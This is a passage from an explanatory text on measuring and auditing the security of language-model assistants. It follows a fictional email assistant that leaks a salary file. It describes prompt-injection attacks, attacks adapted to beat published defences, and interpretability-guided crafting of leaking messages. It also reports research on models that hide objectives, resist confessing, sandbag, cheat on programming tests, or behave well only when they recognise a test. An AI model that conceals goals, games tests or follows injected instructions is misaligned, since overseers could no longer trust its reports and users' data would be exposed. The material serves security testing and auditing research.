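
```
overall rate = (1 − h) × rate on ordinary email + h × rate on hostile email
```

Here h is the hostile share of all email. If one email in 10,000 is hostile and half of those succeed, the assistant fails on 50 emails in a million even if it never fails on ordinary email. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that the usual measurements don't give this overall rate. Developers either count how many of a fixed set of attacks succeed or forecast risk from the volume of use. The company can't look up h, and the failure rate on hostile email changes whenever an attacker improves his wording.

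The NCSC warns that if outsiders know which open model a service is based on, they can develop an attack on that model and then use it against the service. For example, an attacker who guesses that a company's assistant runs on a Qwen model can try a million messages on his own computer and send the assistant only the best one.

### Too many inputs to try

Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 152,064 entries, so there are about 10⁵¹⁸ (152,064¹⁰⁰) possible inputs of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A computer that had tested a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

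Ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of 100 one-byte characters. Testers do not have to try them all, because code handles groups of inputs in the same way. The hand-written access check refuses all strangers by the same rule, so a tester needs to try only one or two.

A language model's inputs don't fall into such groups, even when they have the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would give a harmful answer 0.02 per cent of the time to the original wording and 45 per cent of the time to the worst rewording.

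### Fuzzing and the search for a measure of progress

Fuzzers can also try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, yet they find many bugs in code. They detect failures from crashes and measure progress by coverage, a record of which lines of the program have run.

A program might open a file only if its first four characters are `%PDF`. Random characters would match about once in 4 billion tries. But if the program compares one character at a time, a correct first character makes a new line of code run. The fuzzer keeps that input, changes it further, and can reach the rest of the program within a few thousand tries.

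Line coverage is useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one position in a layer, with its weighted sum and its fixed function. A set of tests covers a neuron if at least one test makes its activation exceed a threshold. The 10,000 pictures in a standard test set of handwritten digits together covered between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three small networks, which seemed to leave room for further testing. DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised coverage and made several networks for the same task disagree. Disagreement replaced a crash as the sign of an error, but this check misses any mistake that all the networks share.

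*TensorFuzz* (2018) built on the idea by adapting coverage-guided fuzzing to networks. The survey *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage, a measure of which statements in a program have run.

Neuron coverage is less comparable to code coverage than it looks. A bug in a line of code has no effect until that line runs, so running every line is a minimum requirement for testing. A neuron takes part in many behaviours, and activating it once tests only one of them. Bollig's second network, which almost returns the larger of two numbers, has three neurons with ReLU. For the inputs 3 and 2, their sums are 1.39, 1.96 and 1.03. All three are positive, so this single test covers every neuron. The output of 3.049 looks right, but the network still fails on −5 and −3.

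In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether higher neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified existing methods for generating misleading pictures by adding a term that rewards coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were biased towards some classes. A 2019 study had already reported the result stated in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

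*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a finer measure, which divides the range of values each neuron took on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. In Bollig's network, just requiring each neuron to be on in some test and off in another would lead a tester to negative inputs. But the failure there depends on the combination of all three neurons being off at once. The MLPs in Qwen's model have 28 × 18,944 = 530,432 intermediate positions, too many to test every combination. Coverage can help a tester notice that her inputs are too alike, but high coverage is no reason to stop testing.

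### Adversarial examples

Gradients guide a tester better than coverage does, and researchers used them to find adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make the model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a classifier mislabels a picture after changes too small for a person to see.

Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 numbers in a picture by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who follows the slopes raises every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other number by 0.01. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but together they move it by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. A tester who added only random noise would therefore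 see a stable classifier and miss an attack with about a hundred times the effect.

This explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that make the network so sensitive to them. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that such weights often reflect real patterns in the data. They took pictures from ten classes, altered each slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, almost every label looked wrong. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and it correctly identified about 63 per cent of unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart in unaltered pictures.

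The office input in the access check is a pattern of this sort. It predicted every answer in the log, but it is fragile because a stranger can change it by walking into the office.

The online journal Distill published several replies that year. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw the result as one case of a wider problem, which is that models rely on superficial patterns that also fail when pictures are blurred or foggy, with no attacker involved. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learned nothing useful, and concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs can exist. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the fragile patterns were little help to networks trained without labels, which suggests that the patterns are less a property of the data than the original experiment implied.

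A small change to the access check produces a bug like Nakkiran's. If the check has a fourth input that was 0 in every row of the log, the slope for that input's weight is always zero, so training never changes the weight from its random starting value. If that value is 0.6, anyone who can set the input to 1 scores at least 0.6 and gets in, even though the weight doesn't reflect any pattern in the data.

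Models that learned from similar data tend to share fragile patterns, so an attack that works on one may work on another. A flaw that comes from an accident of the starting values is more likely to be peculiar to one model. Random tests would probably miss either kind of flaw.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence with a published collection of earlier attacks. They can easily repeat such a test and compare results across models, but the attacks were not designed for the new defence.

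In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get answers the model's developer trained it to refuse. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, others retrained the model, and others put a detector beside it. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

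The researchers then adapted their attacks to each defence and used ample computing power. They succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases against most of the 12 defences. Two defences had let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and compared their results with those of automated search on a subset of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of these scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

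The researchers tested each defence on roughly the benchmark from its original paper, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They deliberately set no tight budget, so the results don't show how long an ordinary criminal would need. Attacks succeeded less often against one detector than against most defences, at 71 per cent, and the researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the comparison undermines any claim of security that rests on a fixed list of tests, because a developer can train a model until it passes them all, much as the access check fitted every row of its log.

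Even an adaptive test can prove only that an attack exists. If the testers don't find one, other people, or the same people with more time, still might. Ruling out every attack would take a proof that covers all inputs.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers are looking for ways around the 3/n limit for failures that happen by chance rather than by attack. Under this limit, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would require 3 million tests without a failure.

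Importance sampling makes a failure common, counts it, and corrects the count. Suppose the original assistant leaks a document in one answer in 10,000 to a certain email, and an altered copy leaks in one answer in 10. A thousand answers from the copy contain about 100 leaks. If each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, the analyst counts it as a thousandth of a leak:

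```
100 leaks × 1/1,000  ÷  1,000 answers  =  0.0001
```

She can calculate the correction because both models give a probability for every token. Angell and colleagues made the altered copies by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. Their estimates matched those from direct counting but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

The method gives a wrong estimate if the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. If the original sometimes forwards a whole file and sometimes quotes it in a summary, a copy that only forwards files will leave the summaries out of the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when failures have become frequent in the copy.

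*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a newer method for models whose base version is available. ALE compares the token probabilities of the base model and its fine-tuned version, then pushes them in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning until the failure becomes common. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. A sample of 2,000 answers typically contained no failures before or after fine-tuning, so the researchers couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand answers. ALE needed about 1,000 labelled answers, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Across 41 cases, 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of the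 directly measured rate.

The company's analyst has both models, as the method requires. But the tuning firm trained the model on business letters and wasn't trying to prevent leaks, so reversing its changes may not make leaks more common.

These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead estimated how often random inputs lead a model to choose a particular token. They used models with one to four layers, and tokens whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method they tested could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion runs.

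They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that don't need to find such an input. The best of these other methods splits the activations from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 real cases into over 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. But importance sampling depends on finding an input that produces the token, which may be as hard for the tester as for an attacker.

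In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reassessed these methods on the same models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the pairing method gave estimates that were too high. False zeros are more dangerous than overestimates when making a security decision. Parulekar and Liu's own method treats a very rare event as a series of less rare steps, just as six one-in-ten events in a row can make up a one-in-a-million event. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered.

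### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a set of test inputs that may contain no failures. They measure how likely each input is to cause a failure, then extend the trend among the ten riskiest to a much larger number of inputs. On a suitable scale, the trend is close to a straight line. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the email assistant, using two points instead of ten. For every tenfold increase in emails, the logarithm of the risk shrinks by a quarter.

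| Emails | Chance that the riskiest one causes a leak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to predict a particular number of failures. They assumed that later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt.

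The first assumption can fail without any attacker. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One cause of such errors is a kind of input that is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to turn up in deployment, so the line describes only the inputs the tester had. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and this also improved the forecasts on these prompts.

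### Testing the assistant and reporting the result

The analyst sets up a copy of the assistant with a recorder in place of the mail server. She adds a fake salary file to the documents, containing a 12-digit number that appears nowhere else. She counts any message to an outside address that contains the number as a failure. A simple program can check for this, which makes such a leak almost as easy to detect as a crash. The program would miss a leak that left the number out, so she also reads 200 outgoing messages herself.

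She runs 10,000 archived emails through the model and finds no failures. Two outside specialists then spend ten working days trying to extract the file by email. On the third day they find a message that works in 6 of 20 runs. She reports the two tests separately.

| | Ordinary email | Hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 messages drawn at random from last year's archive | Messages that the testers wrote and revised after each attempt |
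| Testers | The company's analyst | Two outside specialists |
| What they knew | Not relevant | The model file, the company's rules and the application's code |
| Effort | One answer per message | Ten working days and one rented processor |
| Result | No leaks; a rate of at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence | The best message leaked the file in 6 of 20 runs |
| Not tested | Attachments; exchanges over several days | Attachments; exchanges over several days |

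She attaches the hash of the model file and the settings. If the company receives 1,000 emails a day, the limit for ordinary email still allows a leak every three or four days. For the hostile message, 6 leaks in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 12 and 54 per cent, and a sender can try again.

If the specialists had found nothing, she would have written that two people with full knowledge of the system failed to extract the file in ten days. She could not have applied the 3/n limit to their attempts, however many they made, because the attempts weren't a random sample of what the next attacker will try. She keeps their successful message to test future versions, though a version that withstands it might still reveal the file when somebody rewords the message.

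## Reading the parameters

The specialists' hostile message proves that the assistant can leak the salary file. It doesn't show what inside the model causes the leak, or whether the model has other behaviours that nobody has triggered yet. The company has all 7.6 billion parameters on its own server, so the analyst can look for answers in them.

### What a compiled program still contains

Security analysts often study software without its source code. They work from the binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source. A disassembler, which displays those instructions in readable form, might show the hand-written access check like this:

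```
4010  load     r1, [r8 + 16]
4014  load     r2, [r9 + 24]
4018  compare  r1, r2
401C  jump to 4080 if equal
4020  load     r3, [r8 + 32]
4024  compare  r3, 1
4028  jump to 4080 if equal
402C  call     5200
```

The names `user.id` and `user.is_admin` have disappeared, but two comparisons still lead to the same address, 4080. If the code at that address sends a document, the analyst has found the access check. She can then look for every instruction that writes to position 32 of the user's record to find out who can become an administrator.

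The processor multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a sum, whether the network is processing a recipe or a salary list. Unlike program code, the weights contain no comparisons, jumps or calls, and no address marks where the weights for one task end and those for another begin.

In the 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a binary, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the computer's memory. Someone who takes a binary apart has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Olah thinks the same task is central for networks, because a parameter only describes how one activation affects another. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he adds that training goes directly from a goal to the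 parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to recover something that does the job of source code.

None of the 3,584 numbers that represent each token inside Qwen's model has to mean anything by itself, though they are the obvious candidates for variables. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble such a list with an invertible matrix and undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights. The model would give the same answers, even though every position in the list would hold something different.

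The positions inside an MLP, called neurons, are less arbitrary because a fixed function acts on each one separately. This makes training somewhat more likely to give a concept its own neuron, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

### Three features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents, and they usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If the activations are a list of two numbers, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more features than there are directions at right angles, using directions that partly overlap.

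Suppose a network has two numbers to record three features of a text: whether it mentions salaries, whether it comes from an outsider, and whether it is in German. The network represents these features as directions 120 degrees apart.

```
salaries = ( 1,    0   )
outsider = (−0.5,  0.87)
German   = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, position by position, and adds the results. For a text about salaries, this gives 1 for the salaries feature, but also −0.5 for each of the other two features. ReLU removes this error by setting negative values to zero.

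| Features present | Activation | Readings: salaries, outsider, German | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Salaries and outsider | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when only one feature is present. When an outsider writes about salaries, two features are present, and each reading falls to half its proper value. A text with all three features gives the same readings as a text with none.

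Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. When the features were usually present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. Storing an extra feature lowers the error when that feature occurs, but the overlap between directions raises the error when two features occur together. Rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap adds little error.

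In a space with many dimensions, the overlap can be small. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.017, instead of 0.5. A hundred unrelated features present at once would typically disturb a reading by about 0.17. This leaves room for far more than 3,584 features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks applies to real ones, but their account explains why neurons in language models are so hard to label.

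Superposition works best on ordinary text, but an attacker can combine features that rarely occur together in the training data.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from a model's activations. To build one that detects outside email, the analyst runs the model on 1,000 messages labelled "outside" or "internal" and records the 3,584 activations for each message's last token at one layer. She fits a weight for each activation, then tests the probe on messages she didn't use to fit it.

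```
probe score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + ... + w3584 × h3584 + b
```

Probes take little compute and can run while the assistant works. But a probe detects only what its builder trains it to detect, and because it learns from examples, it can go wrong just as the learned access check did. If every outside message in the sample has a long signature, the probe may learn to detect signatures instead. In the two-dimensional network, a probe that raises an alarm when the reading for salaries exceeds 0.6 makes no mistakes on texts with a single feature, but it raises no alarm when an outsider writes about salaries.

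A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations may contain it without any effect on the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

An analyst who doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features from a large dictionary. It takes a token's list of activations, h, computes a list f of the strength of each feature, and uses f to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h.

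```
features:        f = ReLU(E × h + c)
reconstruction:  ĥ = D × f + b
loss:            (squared distance between h and ĥ) + λ × (sum of f)
```

Training adjusts E, D, b and c on activations from a large amount of text. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of features, so that only a few have values above zero for any token. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

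The penalty makes the dictionary slightly underestimate the strength of a feature. If one feature is present with strength 1 and the dictionary's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Some newer designs avoid this error.

A more serious distortion affects which features the dictionary contains. In the two-dimensional network, an outsider's text about salaries gives the activation (0.5, 0.87). The dictionary can represent this activation as two features of strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ, or as one new feature that points in exactly that direction, with a penalty of λ. If such texts are common enough and the dictionary has room for another feature, training favours the merged feature, although the network itself never stored such a feature.

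Dictionaries are also large. One with 65,536 features for each of the 28 layers in Qwen's model would have about 13 billion parameters, more than the model itself. At one minute per feature, a person would take about three and a half years to read all the labels without a break, compared with 241 years for the model's parameters.

The information a dictionary leaves out may matter more than the dictionary's size. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. They accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so up to 35 per cent was missing. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq doubts that overall scores reveal how much such gaps matter in large models, and he questions whether a model's features have to form a dictionary at all. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, he suggests as a thought experiment that one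 could destroy 95 per cent of GPT-4's internal circuits and still get most common predictions roughly right. An analyst looking for security flaws faces a similar problem. A behaviour that appears in one email in a million contributes almost nothing to an average score, so a dictionary could miss it and still score highly.

### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features without showing how one leads to another. Attribution graphs trace the steps between a particular prompt and the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer model (*Circuit Tracing*), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

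1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLPs do instead of copying activations. For Haiku it had 30 million features.
2. They run a prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of the MLP neurons. Error nodes supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, exactly as they were in the original run.
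4. They calculate how strongly each feature affects every later feature and the output.
5. They delete weak connections, then group related features by hand and label the groups.
6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

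This is close to following a value through ordinary code, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. People also have to do much of the interpretation, although *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the grouping of features. On two simple questions about capitals, its simplified graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53. This score measures how much of the route from prompt to answer runs through features rather than through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

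Fixed attention patterns are especially limiting for anyone investigating prompt injection. A graph can show what happened after the model used the sentence in white text from the outsider's email, but not why the model gave that sentence so much weight.

A transcoder can also reproduce a network's output while misrepresenting how the network computes it. In small artificial networks whose workings researchers knew in advance, transcoders sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, hosts the results.

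### Steering as a test of cause

The swap from Texas to California is an example of steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs. In its simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activation h:

```
h  ←  h + α × v
```

If the explanation is right, steering should change the output as predicted. Steering therefore gives stronger evidence than a probe, which shows only that a property and an activation are correlated.

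Steering can have unintended effects. In the two-dimensional network, adding the direction for "outsider" to a text about salaries raises the outsider reading from −0.5 to 0.5, but it also halves the reading for salaries. A large α can push the activation far outside its normal range, where the model may behave in ways it never would without steering. In one set of experiments, models steered towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have. A careful test therefore compares the result with that of a random change of the same size, and covers several strengths.

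### Reading words the model has not written

The Jacobian lens, the most prominent new method of 2026, translates an activation into words that the model might later say, without needing a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic presented the work to general readers in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

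A Jacobian is a table of slopes. This one records how much each number in a token's list at a given layer affects each number in the final-layer lists of that token and later ones. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to reduce the influence of any one context, so the result reflects the words an activation tends to produce in general.

```
J      = average of the slopes from this layer to the final layer
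words  = softmax(U × normalise(J × h))
```

U is the output token table, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words describe the activation. When the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" at a word unrelated to fruit.

Gurnee and colleagues found that these readable directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer. To test the directions' effect, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping the lens's own directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. They also split the model's full representation of each item into a readable part and a remainder. Swapping the readable part worked in 59 per cent of trials and swapping the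 remainder in only 5 per cent, although the remainder held about 93 per cent of the representation's variation. An ordinary probe could easily pick up the remainder and mislead the analyst about what drives the answer.

The lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 registered suspicious search results as a prompt injection. In a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". It also revealed signs that models recognised a test as artificial, and suppressing those signs sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had not appeared in the original test. A model may therefore pass a safety test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

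The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that fit into a single token. Since it misses at least 90 per cent of the variation, finding nothing doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. The malicious model was also a known case, and signs of a behaviour are easier to recognise when one already knows what the model was trained to do.

### Blind audits

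In a fairer test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that rate answers during training, even at the user's expense, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

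The successful teams could read the parameters, but they could also search the training data, which the company in the example can't do. Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), teams tried to identify models that deliberately underperform in tests, but could not do so with prompts alone.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta. One copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another became more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers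 then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
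|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers whose opening words the tool chose | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the tools that read or changed activations matched the three best testing tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

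Individual cases were more encouraging. One model opposed AI regulation whenever a specific law came up, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features for AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with the testing tool that chose the model's opening words.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe how a tool can find evidence that an agent then fails to use. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model even when the researchers used it, and a better investigator might have done more with the same readings.

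On this evidence, reading the parameters doesn't beat well-designed testing on average, but the comparison has limits. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model without one. The best testing tools also bypassed the usual chat format. Many online services don't allow this, so having the model file can improve an audit even if nobody reads the weights.

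### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces a particular behaviour by itself. In the learned access check, inputs can stand in for neurons. If an owner at the office asks for a document, the office input alone contributes 0.67, which is enough to open it, so the office input is a sufficient circuit for that request. The office input alone also matches the full check on all three rows of the log.

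But the circuit does not match the check on every request. An owner of the document who is also an administrator and works from home scores 0.67 on the check and gets in, while the circuit outputs 0 and denies access. Trying all eight requests would reveal this exception. In a large network, an explanation could agree with the model on every tested input and still be wrong about an untested one that matters for security.

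The number of possible subsets of the 530,432 MLP positions in Qwen's model has about 160,000 digits, so a search for circuits would need a method that avoids trying them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for many kinds of circuit, no fast method works on every network made of MLP layers, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

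- Deciding whether a circuit below a given size reproduces the output for one input is NP-complete.
- Requiring the circuit to work for every possible input is harder still.
- Shallow networks do not make these problems easy, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

A quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal and is easy to find. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, but it may include many unnecessary neurons. An analyst can list the neurons in any order and remove them from one end. The behaviour is present with all of them and absent with none, so at some point removing a single neuron must eliminate it. She can find such a point among 530,432 positions in about 20 tests by halving the range each time. Adolfi and colleagues think that common automated methods succeed because they solve this easier problem,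 which would also explain why their circuits are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works on every network, but one might still work on Qwen's model. Training might produce networks whose structure makes them easier to analyse, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Solvers also handle many practical cases of NP-complete problems. The results do rule out a tool that quickly finds the smallest explanation for any network, much as Rice's theorem rules out a perfect tool for analysing code. Some researchers now look for circuits with mathematical guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

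### Can anyone read the whole program?

Olah is optimistic about reading a network's parameters because they are a finite description of what it does. Someone reading them has to understand only that description, rather than test an astronomical number of inputs. People do eventually understand large binaries such as operating systems. Olah expects reading a network to be at least as difficult, and warns against hoping for short, simple explanations. The Jacobian lens gives his optimism some support, since it found readable directions that affect a model's output without anyone labelling millions of features first.

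Sceptics doubt that a network divides into parts that a person can understand separately. Bytes in a computer's memory usually hold one thing each, but that is because programmers and processor designers arranged them that way. Bushnaq suspects that a network's features are not separate directions. If so, a larger dictionary may only misdescribe the network in more detail. Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about their own work. They compare it with early biology, call the notion of a feature "fuzzy", and say the field is still searching for the right abstractions.

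The comparison with binaries is weakest when it comes to checking the result. An engineer who has translated a function back into source code can compile it and run the program with it in place of the original. Interpretability researchers who replace part of a model with an interpretable version still need error nodes, which add back the difference between the replacement's output and the original's. A partial account is still a discovery for scientists who want to know whether a model plans ahead, but it can't assure a security analyst that no route leads to the salary file, because the missing part could contain one.

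### Reading the example model

The company's analyst first returns to the question of whether the tuning firm really used business letters. She has both Qwen's model and the firm's uncompressed version. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who used an AI agent to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data more accurately than prompting did.

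She runs both models on 1,000 encyclopedia passages, subtracts Qwen's activations from those of the firm's model, and reads the average difference with a Jacobian lens. The top words include "invoice", "regards" and "delivery", which makes the firm's account look more plausible. But 20 unusual documents among the 6,000 letters would make up only 0.3 per cent of the training data and might not change the average enough to notice.

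Next she examines the hostile message. An attribution graph would be useful, but *circuit-tracer*, a free tool on PyPI for making them, requires transcoders already trained for the model. Transcoders trained on the original Qwen model would describe the firm's copy less accurately. So she uses the lens again and compares the message with the same message without the white sentence. After the white sentence, the lens shows "forward" and "confidential" in the middle layers, but no word such as "suspicious" or "injection".

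To test whether the first of these matters, she suppresses the direction for "forward" and runs the message 200 times.

| Change to the activations | Leaks in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Suppress "forward" | 9 |
| Suppress a random direction by the same amount | 61 |

The direction clearly contributes to this leak. It isn't the only cause, because nine leaks remain after she suppresses it. Suppressing it also stops the assistant from forwarding harmless messages when employees ask. She repeats the test on the compressed model, the one the company runs, and gets similar numbers.

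She passes the finding to the two specialists, who use it to write messages that never mention forwarding but activate the same direction. Two of the first ten messages make the model leak the file, and her earlier collection of hostile phrases contained nothing like them.

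## Proving that a model has a property

The two specialists can keep writing messages that make the assistant leak the salary file, and the analyst cannot tell from their tests or her readings of the activations when they have found them all. A proof could show that no such messages remain, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification for every input in a stated set, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did for their code. Researchers have built tools that do this automatically for neural networks, though so far mostly for small ones.

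### What a verifier has to decide

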